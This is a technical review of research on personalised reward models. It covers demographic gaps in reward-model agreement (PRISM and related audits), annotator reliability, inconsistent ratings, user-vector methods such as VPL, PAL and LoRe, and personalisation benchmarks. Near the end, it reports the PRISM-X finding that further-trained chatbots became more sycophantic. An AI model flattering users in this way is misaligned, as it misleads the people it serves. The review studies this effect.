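*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the main source of evidence on demographic groups. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, filled in a survey and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Group membership affected what people asked about. The researchers sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and used regressions to predict each topic from gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion. They found that 11% of the coefficients passed a threshold that 1% would pass by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender. Group membership is therefore a possible confounder, but the groups' prompts overlapped more than these differences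 might suggest. In 84% of small clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be.

Groups also preferred different language models. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy.

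In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used PRISM to test nine existing reward models, none of which takes the user's demographics as an input. For each group, they calculated how often each model ranked two responses in the same order as the participant. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

| Attribute | Gap, smallest to largest across models | Models with $p < 0.01$ |
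|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 1 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 3 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 5 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 of 9 |

The gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be large when some groups are small, which may be why English proficiency has wide gaps but few significant results. The $p$-values are also probably too low, because the test assumes comparisons are independent, but each participant supplied many comparisons.

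Even a real gap in how often a reward model agrees with two groups may not come from a difference in taste. Suppose the model ranks every pair as both groups would on careful reflection. If one group's choices match its considered view 90% of the time and the other's 75% of the time, the agreement gap is 15 percentage points, although the model represents both groups equally well. Groups that ask harder questions, or see responses of more similar quality, would also show lower agreement.

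Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group and scored the answers with a reward model. Answers from a non-religious perspective averaged −6.33 and those from a Buddhist perspective −7.23. American perspectives averaged −5.30 and Latin American ones −6.10. These scores may reflect how GPT-4o portrays each group more than what its members think. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared survey answers simulated by language models with real ones and found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the simulated answers.

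Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, avoided simulated people by using real survey answers. Seven reward models scored the answer options to 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. Yang turned the scores for each question into a distribution of opinion,

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

where $q$ is the question and $c$ is an answer option, and then measured how close this was to the answers of 60 demographic groups. An alignment of 1 means that the two distributions are identical. Yang did the same with PRISM, using a different measure of distance.

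Alignment varied more with the choice of reward model than with the choice of group. On PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for one model to 0.930 for another. But the models tended to rank the groups in the same order. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, and the models aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education. The order was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and much less so for ethnic groups (0.3). Prompts that asked a model to favour a particular group did not overcome these differences.

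A weakness of the alignment measure is that it depends on how far apart a model's scores are. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a question with two options. A reward model that scores the options equally implies a 50–50 split and gets an alignment of 0.9. One that puts the group's favourite option 3 points ahead implies a split of 95 to 5 and gets 0.65, even though it picks the right option. Models whose scores are close together will therefore look well aligned, especially with groups whose members disagree. This could partly explain the consistent order, since it would favour the same groups in every such model.

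### Whether groups predict individuals

A developer may learn little about any one member of a group from a difference between group averages. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership adds when a model is already given each annotator's identity. They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 people on whether online comments were toxic.

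The baseline model had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each annotator. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, shared by all its members. A third kept these group layers but assigned annotators to groups at random, to check whether any gain came just from the extra parameters. The group layers brought no significant improvement for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women, the baseline scored 62.2 on a measure of accuracy that gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight. The version with real groups scored 62.3, and the version with random groups scored 62.4.

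This doesn't show that groups are the same. The annotator layers learned from an average of 22 judgments per person, so they may already have picked up whatever the group label would have added. The researchers also tested only one attribute at a time, with a fairly small language model.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed both limits in a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. The model saw either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an annotator ID, or both.

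On new texts rated by annotators the model had seen in training, demographics helped a little and the annotator's ID helped much more. Adding demographics to the ID brought no further gain. For new annotators, demographics barely helped. If the model had learned how, say, older women judge politeness, it should have been able to apply this to an older woman it had not seen before.

The gain for familiar annotators came mostly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set. There was no consistent gain for common combinations. The model apparently used a rare profile in place of an annotator ID to learn one person's habits.

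Other evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Fleisig and colleagues in which adding demographics to the text improved predictions, while adding annotator IDs made them worse. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that descriptions of a person's values were more informative than demographics in four of five datasets, but that using both usually worked best.

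Annotator IDs may also help reward models less than they help these classifiers. On a five-point scale, an ID identifies annotators who rate everything highly, and this alone improves predictions. When an annotator compares two responses, that habit raises both ratings and doesn't affect which one they prefer. None of the experiments measures how much of the gain comes from rating habits and how much from taste, although only taste matters for a personalised reward model.

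### Careless annotators and dissenting ones

A developer who estimates $\beta_i$ can give careful annotators more influence on the reward. Methods that do this usually assume that all annotators are trying to report the same preference. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) explicitly assumes that a true preference exists and that the method has to recover it while estimating each annotator's reliability.

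Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and allow negative values. Their method, for training simulated robots, multiplies the reward gap by a trust parameter $\alpha_k$ for each expert $k$:

$$\Pr(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[R(i)-R(j)]\big)$$

An expert whose choices are unrelated to the reward gets an $\alpha_k$ near zero. If an expert consistently picks the worse behaviour, $\alpha_k$ turns negative and the method learns from the reversed choices. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every $\alpha_k$ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the choices alone can't show which group of experts is right. The method starts by weighting all experts equally, so the majority determines the sign of the learned reward. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the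 time.

This makes sense if the minority are saboteurs, but not if they just have different tastes. Suppose 60% of annotators value jargon at +1 and 40% value it at −1, and the dataset contains only comparisons about jargon. The average value is +0.2, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled choices gives +0.19. With trust parameters, the best fit is a reward of +1, with $\alpha = 1$ for the majority and $\alpha = -1$ for the minority. The model now predicts everyone's choices better, but its reward is the majority's taste, and the fit has counted the minority's choices as further evidence for that taste. If the method doesn't allow negative $\alpha$, the minority gets $\alpha = 0$ and the reward is still +1.

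Real annotators agree about many other things, such as accuracy, so someone with an unusual taste would normally keep a positive $\beta_i$, though it would be lower than it should be. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated reliabilities for the annotators of MultiPref and found most of them close to 1, with a tail of much lower values that remained even when the method started by assuming that nearly everyone was reliable. The method lowers its estimate of an annotator's reliability when their labels keep conflicting with the model's current preferences. Both carelessness and dissent would cause that, so the tail could contain careless annotators, dissenting ones or both.

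### Choices that people don't repeat

Repeated questions can help tell careless annotators from dissenting ones. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats, which are pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, in two datasets: PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper counts a pair as inconsistent if the two scores are at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

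In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and language model were identical. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attribute 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers people give when they have no opinion. They attribute another 14 to preferences people formed on the spot, such as a judgement of whether a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model is balanced or evasive. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

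These are all ratings, and comparisons might be more stable. PRISM's participants first saw up to four responses side by side, so a participant could have scored the same greeting high next to poor replies and low next to good ones. That would count as inconsistency here, even if they would always have ranked the same replies in the same order.

Inconsistent raters also had different standards. In PluriHarms, people with above-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use them to screen for it when recruiting.

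The rating scale itself could produce part of this pattern, so it doesn't follow that nearly one in five verdicts had been wrong. Someone who rates almost everything above 90 can hardly give two scores 15 points apart, so strict raters will look consistent. Removing the other raters then makes the panel stricter, which would change verdicts even if everyone were equally careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

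They also consider the objection that a better noise model, such as one with a $\beta$ for each annotator, could account for the inconsistency. They reply that a made-up preference contains some information about what people care about, while a non-attitude contains none, and a single noise parameter treats the two alike. Another problem is that people who are careful about medical advice may still rate greetings at random, so $\beta$ would have to vary with the item as well as the annotator.

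### Comparing annotators only with themselves

Researchers can remove the effects of some rating habits without estimating them. Econometricians often compare each person only with themselves, so anything constant about the person cancels out. *ResponseRank* applies this idea to signs of how strongly someone preferred the winning response, such as how quickly they chose it.

Suppose a fast reader takes 2 seconds over an easy choice and 4 over a hard one, and a slow reader takes 6 and 12. If a developer pools these times, the slow reader's easy choice looks harder than the fast reader's hard one. *ResponseRank* instead sorts each annotator's comparisons separately, from fastest to slowest, and then discards the ID. Training looks for rewards that reproduce these rankings. If $s_1$ is the reward gap in an annotator's faster comparison and $s_2$ the gap in the slower one, the probability of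 the observed order is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. This pushes both gaps above zero, so that the preferred responses score higher. With only one comparison in the ranking, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The finished reward model takes only the prompt and response as input, so it works for users who never labelled anything.

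In simulations where annotators differed in speed, the method needed 61–83% as much data as standard training to reach the same performance. Results on MultiPref were weaker. Using response times within each annotator didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions before submitting. Using each annotator's own statement of whether a preference was clear or slight raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking comparisons by how many annotators agreed, without separating the annotators, raised it by 3.0 points. The adjustment is sound in principle, but it hasn't been shown to help on real chatbot data.

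It also corrects only for rating habits. If one annotator likes jargon and another dislikes it, a single reward model still has to learn from both, even when their comparisons are sorted separately.

### The case for withholding identity

One argument against giving a reward model demographic labels is that it will stereotype people. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group like jargon. A chatbot that writes in one style for everyone disappoints half its users. Choosing the style by group reduces that to 40%, but only by assuming that people are typical of their group.

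In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for seven language models, using the profiles and answers of 1,000 participants in the World Values Survey. Each model answered 55 questions with and without a participant's demographic profile. For five of the models, the profile brought the answers closer to the participant's own. For the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-72B, the average correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.62. But for 83% of participants, this model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the participant's group than the participant's own answers were. This figure is about 50% if another real member of the group takes the model's place.

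A high figure is partly unavoidable, because the best guess about someone from a demographic profile alone is close to the group's typical answer. Zhong and colleagues have stronger evidence of stereotyping in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was still 69% even though the profile made the model less accurate, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.55.

A demographic label is also an unreliable input. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, 2026) reports that different cues for the same group, such as names, change a language model's responses in ways that only partly overlap. Even the direction of the difference between two groups can depend on the cue. A reward model trained with one kind of cue might therefore behave differently when a deployed chatbot receives another.

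Privacy is a separate concern. Because rare profiles work like IDs, age, gender, race and education together can single out an annotator, even in a dataset without names. PRISM uses pseudonyms and its terms forbid attempts to identify participants, but Kirk and colleagues warn that risks remain because the conversations are sensitive. Users of the finished chatbot may also not want to disclose their ethnicity or religion.

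Many people would object to the result even if the labels were accurate and freely given. Two users who ask the same question about a medicine could get different answers because of their ethnicity. Sometimes this would be useful, but a user who sees only one answer can't judge whether the difference is justified.

The main reply is that a reward model without demographic inputs is not neutral. Li and colleagues and Yang both tested reward models that received no information about users, and the models still agreed with some groups more than others. When annotators disagree, pooling their labels favours the tastes of those who supplied most of them, as it did with the experts and novices in the jargon example.

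Kirk and colleagues simulated how the choice of raters affects people outside the sample. They repeatedly drew participants from PRISM's US sample, picked the language model that each group rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. Samples of men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than the models chosen by representative samples of the same size. Samples of white participants tended to choose models with higher average ratings across the population, but non-white participants were worse off. The overall average alone would have shown only an improvement.

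Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps in their audit arose because companies recruit many labellers from a few countries where wages are low and English is good. This is plausible but untested, since Li and colleagues did not know who had labelled the training data. They also tried to reduce the gaps in two reward models by fine-tuning them to give equal scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives. The average agreement gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other. But both models became worse at ordinary tasks, and the second model's accuracy on chat questions, for example, fell from 91.6% to 81.8%.

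A less drastic remedy is to give more weight to labels from underrepresented groups, such as the novices in the jargon example, but this can't satisfy everyone. In the US sample, even the most popular language model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared among the four responses. And a company that protects privacy by never recording its annotators' demographics can't reweight their labels or find out which groups are missing.

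## Inferring a user's preferences from past behaviour

Nearly all chatbot users have never labelled anything, so annotator IDs don't help predict their preferences. Demographic labels reveal little about individual taste. A user's past choices and messages may reveal more, and researchers have tried several ways of using them in personalised reward models, which score the same response differently for different people.

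### A vector inferred from a few choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents each user by a vector $z$, a list of numbers whose meaning emerges during training. An encoder network estimates $z$ from several comparisons by one person. A second network computes the reward $r(x,y,z)$, and the Bradley-Terry model relates these rewards to the person's choices.

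A few comparisons leave a lot of doubt about someone's taste, so the encoder produces a distribution over possible vectors, $q(z \mid D_i)$, where $D_i$ is the set of comparisons by user $i$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log \Pr(\text{observed choice} \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term favours vectors that predict the person's choices. The second pulls the estimate towards a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for everyone, so a couple of ambiguous answers don't move it far.

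With this method, variational preference learning (VPL), a new user would answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey, and the networks would not change. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the questions expected to be most informative about $z$ gave the same performance with half as many questions.

To test VPL on text, the researchers used UltraFeedback scores to simulate two users, one who always picks the more helpful response and one who always picks the more honest one. They kept only the pairs on which the two users disagree, so any prediction that ignores the user is right for one and wrong for the other. Accuracy was 49.8% with standard training and 74.8% with VPL.

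Choices don't determine the scale of a reward, so the learned gaps between the rewards of different responses can be much larger for one value of $z$ than for another. This makes it harder to train one chatbot for all users. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace a response's reward with its average chance of beating the other responses in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is a Borda count for a single person, so it depends on which other responses the dataset contains.

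A successor, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also weights the vector $z$ more heavily in the score when the user's choices give a clear signal and less heavily when they don't.

### Prototype users and shared features

*PAL* (2024) starts with a small set of prototype users and treats everyone else as a mixture of them. Each prototype is a point in a space that also contains the responses. A user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, and a response scores higher the closer it is to that point:

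$$r_i(x,y) = -\,\big\| f(e(x,y)) - f(Pw_i) \big\|^2$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a language model's numerical representation of the prompt and response, the columns of $P$ are the prototypes, and $w_i$ contains the user's weights, which are never negative and sum to 1. The network $f$ learns which differences between responses matter. A second version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, since a user may want long answers about history and short ones about cooking.

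Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, drop the ideal point and use a weighted sum:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} w_{i,k}\,R_k(x,y)$$

The developer trains the $B$ base rewards $R_k$, which all users share, together with the weights of the users in the dataset. For a new user, the developer freezes the base rewards and fits only that user's few weights from a handful of comparisons.

Suppose there are two base rewards, one that favours technical precision and one that favours easy reading. An answer with jargon scores 3 and 0 on them, and a plain answer scores 1 and 2. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the totals are 2.4 and 1.2, so this user picks the jargon 77% of the time. With the weights reversed, the figure is 23%. (In practice the base rewards have no such labels, and a developer would have to guess what each one measures.)

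Requiring the weights to add up to 1 also limits the effect of a few choices. If a new user picks the jargon four times out of four, an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit would push the gap between the two answers' scores to infinity. Here the gap can't exceed 2, which corresponds to picking the jargon 88% of the time. However, the weights don't separate taste from carelessness, and someone who answers at random ends up with weights near 0.5 each.

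Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use the same weighted sum but learn the weights differently. They argue that fitting a separate model to each user's few comparisons would overfit, so they start every user from a shared set of weights and adjust it with only a few small training steps. During development, they adapt the weights to one part of each user's comparisons, test the result on the rest, and adjust the starting weights and base rewards to improve those test results. They also make users whose choices are hard to predict count more in training, which would otherwise mostly serve the majority.

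### Written profiles

A profile can also be plain text. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), a language model turns a user's labelled comparisons into a short persona, and another language model reads the persona before judging new responses. PLUS, a related method, trains the model that writes the summary. Both methods need past comparisons from a new user. The advantage over a vector is that users could read and correct the summary.

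What makes a good summary of a user's history depends on the task. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the comments that changed their mind. A language model predicted which comments would succeed, with or without a profile drawn from the poster's earlier posts. The paper compares existing ways of summarising a history with a profile writer trained on whether its profiles led to correct predictions.

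The F1 score combines the share of successes found with the share of positive predictions that were right. With GPT-4o mini as the predictor, the existing summaries lowered F1 from 0.25 without a profile to between 0.08 and 0.11, while the trained profiles raised it to 0.28. With Llama 3.3 70B, F1 was 0.33 without a profile, between 0.31 and 0.41 with the existing summaries, and 0.47 with the trained profiles.

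The F1 score depends partly on how often a model predicts success. A second measure, which checks only whether successful comments rank above unsuccessful ones, fell slightly for GPT-4o mini with the trained profiles, from 0.64 to 0.63. So the profiles may have made that model predict success more often without helping it distinguish successful comments from unsuccessful ones. Both measures rose for the two Llama models. The data come from real users, but changing one's mind about an argument is different from preferring one chatbot response to another.

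### Updating the model on the user's choices

The simplest way to use a history is to paste the user's past comparisons into the reward model's input. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models trained this way use the labels showing which response the user chose. They swapped only the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history, and kept the cases where the swap implied the opposite preference on the new pair of responses. A model that used the labels correctly would therefore have changed its answer every time. On average, the models changed 14% of the answers they had originally got right.

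On the dataset with a helpful and an honest user, including the history raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but the model reached only 53% on new pairs. It had apparently learned patterns in the earlier prompts and responses that worked only for the training examples. Telling the model to attend to the labels didn't reliably help, and on a dataset with four types of user it lowered accuracy from 60.5% to 58.8%.

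Wang and colleagues instead use the comparisons to change some of the model's parameters just before it scores a response. Let $k(x,y)$ be the model's internal representation of a response, $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ the representations of the chosen and rejected responses in past comparison $i$, and $W$ the matrix that the method updates. Each comparison changes it by

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k_i^+ - k_i^-)^\top$$

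where $v$ is a direction linked to higher rewards and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the method updates a single layer, the effect on a new response's score is

$$r_u(x,y) - r_0(x,y) = c \sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)\cdot k(x,y)$$

where $r_0$ is the score before the updates and $c$ is a constant. A response gains points for resembling what the user chose and loses points for resembling what the user rejected. If its similarity to a chosen response is 0.9 and to the rejected one 0.4, that comparison adds $0.5c$.

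Swapping all the labels exactly reverses this adjustment, but the prediction stays the same if the adjustment is smaller than the gap between the two responses' original scores. In the label test, the updated models changed their answers 78% of the time.

The method needed four labelled comparisons from each user. With a small Qwen model, it reached 75.4% on the helpful and honest users, compared with 69.6% for Cai and colleagues' method and at most 53.3% for the other methods, including VPL and PLUS. VPL got 50.2%, although its developers had reported 74.8% on data built in the same way. The two experiments used different language models and survey questions, so the discrepancy may be due more to the fragility of VPL's training than to the idea of a user vector.

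### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark for reward models. Its 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society come from a dataset that also contains each person's earlier questions and a list of what that person wanted from an answer, such as advice about communicating with a supervisor. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the person's criteria and one designed to miss them. A reward model is right if it scores the first response higher.

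Most of the tests withheld the user's history. Without it, Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model, scoring 75.94% on lifestyle questions, its best domain, and 72.36% on the arts, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between personal criteria and what most people want. Human annotators also rated the rejected responses as slightly less helpful, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

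Style may have contributed too. A simple classifier that saw only features such as sentence length and punctuation, or the frequency of words like "the" and "of", picked the right response 61% to 65% of the time after training on other pairs from the benchmark. The paper treats these figures as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but the classifier's gain over guessing was more than half that of many of the reward models. However, rewording all the responses hardly changed the accuracy of six reward models.

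The accuracy of existing reward models fell when the researchers added ten of the user's earlier questions to the input. The models had not been trained on such input, and a list of old questions doesn't show what the user wants from the next answer. The researchers then trained a separate model, the planner, to write the user's likely criteria based on the history and the new question. When these criteria replaced the raw history, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without any profile. Gemini 3 Flash reached 98% to 99% accuracy when given the true criteria, although it had also used those criteria to write the responses.

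Training reward models on user profiles gave mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned five types of reward model with and without a profile, which was a written summary of the user. The profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons when the base model was Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 5 of 15 when it was the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model built on the smaller base scored 69% to 71% without a profile, higher than any model built on the larger base scored with one, so the choice of base model mattered more than the profile. The comparison is imperfect because some of the models "without" a profile still received other information about the user.

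The benchmark is a poor test of methods that learn from several choices. Each user contributes only one question, and the histories contain earlier questions but no comparisons. VPL and PAL had to work from a written profile instead of the labelled choices they were designed for. PAL's accuracy of 49% to 51% without the profile therefore doesn't show how it would do with a user who had made twenty choices. The pairs are also unusual because no user chose between the responses, and one response avoids everything the user asked for, which makes it easier to rule out than a good response written for someone else.

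It is also unclear how well the benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness. The researchers used six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses by a small chatbot, and a language model checked the winners against the user's criteria. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models correlated with this test's ranking at only 0.26, though two older benchmarks did worse, at 0.09. The reward model that was least accurate on the benchmark came second in this test.

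### Giving each user someone else's profile

A personalised model can beat a standard one without using information about the user, for instance because its architecture is better. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026) checked for this by giving each user another user's fitted parameters. If the parameters capture personal taste, the swap should make the selected responses worse.

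The test used XRec, a dataset of reviews from Amazon, Yelp and Google. A language model read a summary of the user's tastes and wrote 64 explanations of why the user would like a product or place. Each method then selected one explanation, and the researchers measured its ROUGE-L score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words the explanation shares, in the same order, with the text the user wrote. The users had made no comparisons, so the researchers took up to eight of each user's earlier reviews and counted the candidate closer to the real text as preferred.

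On Amazon reviews, VPL scored 0.263, PAL 0.260 and LoRe 0.250. GPO, which reads the user's labelled examples, scored highest at 0.269. SynthesizeMe's judge scored 0.196, close to a random pick and no better than the same judge without a persona. The trained methods beat SynthesizeMe by more than 0.05, but swapping users changed each one's result by at most 0.0008, so nearly all of their advantage came from what they had learned about users in general.

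In this experiment, the user variable contributed almost nothing, even though each method took it as an input and several selected good responses. The language model had already read the user's profile when it wrote the 64 candidates, so they may all have suited the user's tastes about equally well. If so, the methods only had to find the candidate that read most like a real review, which they could judge the same way for every user. The 0.0008 is also a difference in quality, so the swap could have changed which response won for many users, as long as the new winner was about as close to the user's text.

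The result doesn't carry over to data where people want different things from the same candidates. The helpful and honest users, for example, disagree on every pair, so a model that predicts each of them correctly 75% of the time would be right only 25% of the time if we swapped their histories. PRISM lies somewhere between these extremes, since its responses came from language models that knew nothing about the participants. A swap test on PRISM would show much more about whether these methods learn personal taste from real choices.

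### Simulated users and real ones

Most personalised reward models have been developed on simulated users, who follow a fixed rule and never make mistakes. Bose and colleagues tested the same methods on both simulated and real users. Each simulated user, from the PersonalLLM dataset, has preferences determined by their own mixture of ten existing reward models. The real users are 40 workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts and 1,286 participants in PRISM. The table shows accuracy for users who were not in the training data.

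| Users | Choices from each new user | Shared model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Simulated, similar | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reddit, 100 choices per training user | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, 150 choices per training user | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

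All the methods did far worse on real people. Part of the gap must come from people's inconsistency, which no model can predict. The Reddit results show that personalisation can make up for a weak shared model. With 50% more training data, the shared model improved by 4.3 points and LoRe by only 0.5, so LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4.

On PRISM, VPL scored 64.6% and PAL 70.8% for people in the training data, compared with 64.0% for the shared model, but both did worse than the shared model for new people. They had learned about particular participants but not how to infer a new person's taste from four choices. LoRe scored 71.0% for both groups. Its 10-point lead can't come from a more flexible formula, because LoRe reduces to the shared model when everyone has the same weights. Still, four choices are very few for such a gain, and fifty choices from each Reddit worker brought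 a much smaller one, so the experiment is worth repeating before relying on the result.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 participants from the original PRISM study returned two years later and talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama 3.1 8B. Another was the same model, further trained on all participants' PRISM choices. A third had the same training plus a learned vector for each participant, built as a weighted combination of shared components, much like LoRe's weights. The last received a description of the participant in its prompt.

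People preferred both further-trained chatbots to the other two, but the version with personal vectors was only marginally better than the one trained on pooled choices. The content of the description also made little difference, as a summary of the person's stated preferences and past conversations worked about as well as basic demographics.

This is the most direct evidence on whether personalisation pleases real people, though it concerns chatbots trained directly on choices, without a separate reward model. The gain may have been small because tastes had changed in two years or because the two chatbots wrote similar answers. Pooled training can also pick up some personal taste from the prompt, for instance if people who ask about religion tend to like cautious answers.

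Further training also made the chatbots more sycophantic, more wordy and more likely to act like a friend. People rewarded these traits in a short session, but the researchers worry about their long-term effects. A reward model that closely follows someone's past choices would learn to reward the same traits.

In a parallel version of the study, GPT-4o played each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgments much less well than people's own repeated judgments did. They were also more alike than real users and more influenced by where a response appeared on the screen. Simulations like this can help a developer choose between whole systems, but they are a weak test of a personalised reward model, which has to predict individual judgments.

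### When personalisation is worth the extra noise

A shared reward model is wrong about everyone whose taste differs from the average. A personal estimate removes this error but adds noise, because it is based on few choices. A rough calculation shows when removing the error is worth the added noise.

Suppose people's values for jargon vary around the population average with variance $\tau^2$, in squared units of log-odds. If the developer uses the average for everyone, the expected squared error is $\tau^2$. If the developer estimates each person's value from $n$ of their own comparisons between jargon and plain language, the squared error is about $4/n$, since a single near-even choice carries little information. The personal estimate is better when

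$$n > \frac{4}{\tau^2}$$

The developer needs four comparisons to break even if values have a standard deviation of 1, and sixteen if it is 0.5. The comparisons have to involve jargon, and the user also has tastes in length, tone and much else. Four choices on unrelated topics, as in PRISM, may include none that reveal a particular taste.

Developers can do better by blending the two estimates. The best weight for the personal one is

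$$k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 4/n}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5 and four comparisons, $k$ is 0.2, so the model moves one-fifth of the way from the average to what the person's choices suggest. The expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.20, whereas using the personal estimate alone would raise it to 1. VPL's second training term and Cai and colleagues' shared starting weights also pull estimates towards the average, but neither guarantees the right amount. VPL's results for new PRISM participants suggest that it pulled too little or in the wrong direction.

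The benefits go mainly to people with unusual tastes. Under the same assumptions, inferring preferences lowers the expected squared error from 1 to 0.68 for someone whose value for jargon is one point from the average, but raises it from 0 to 0.04 for someone whose value is exactly average. Average accuracy can therefore hide a large improvement for a minority, so developers should report results for users whose choices the shared model predicts badly.

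Inferring preferences from past behaviour doesn't help if the candidate responses don't differ in ways that people disagree about, as may have happened with XRec. A developer can check whether it helps by scoring new users' choices with a shared model, with each user's own history, and with a stranger's history. If a user's own history does no better than a stranger's, the developer can leave it out so that users don't have to share it.

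## Conversation history and what users say about themselves

A user's earlier messages in a conversation often reveal more about the next answer they need than a profile built from past sessions. Suppose someone planning a dinner mentions a nut allergy, asks for grams after getting a recipe in cups, and then writes "make the second one for six people". A reward model that receives only this last message can't identify which recipe the user means. Its input also leaves out the allergy, the request for grams and the fact that the user is planning a dinner.

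Leaving out the conversation history distorts the reward, as leaving out income did in the grant example. If most users like walnuts in a recipe and a few have said they are allergic, a reward model without the history will score recipes with walnuts higher for everyone, including the allergic users.

Tests of chatbots run into the same problem. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, counts a response as successful only if it meets every constraint still in force at that turn. *ComplexIF* (2026) gives the chatbot the whole conversation but scores only its final response. It discarded 462 of its 10,465 checklist items because they were about an earlier turn or the conversation as a whole and could not be answered from the final response.

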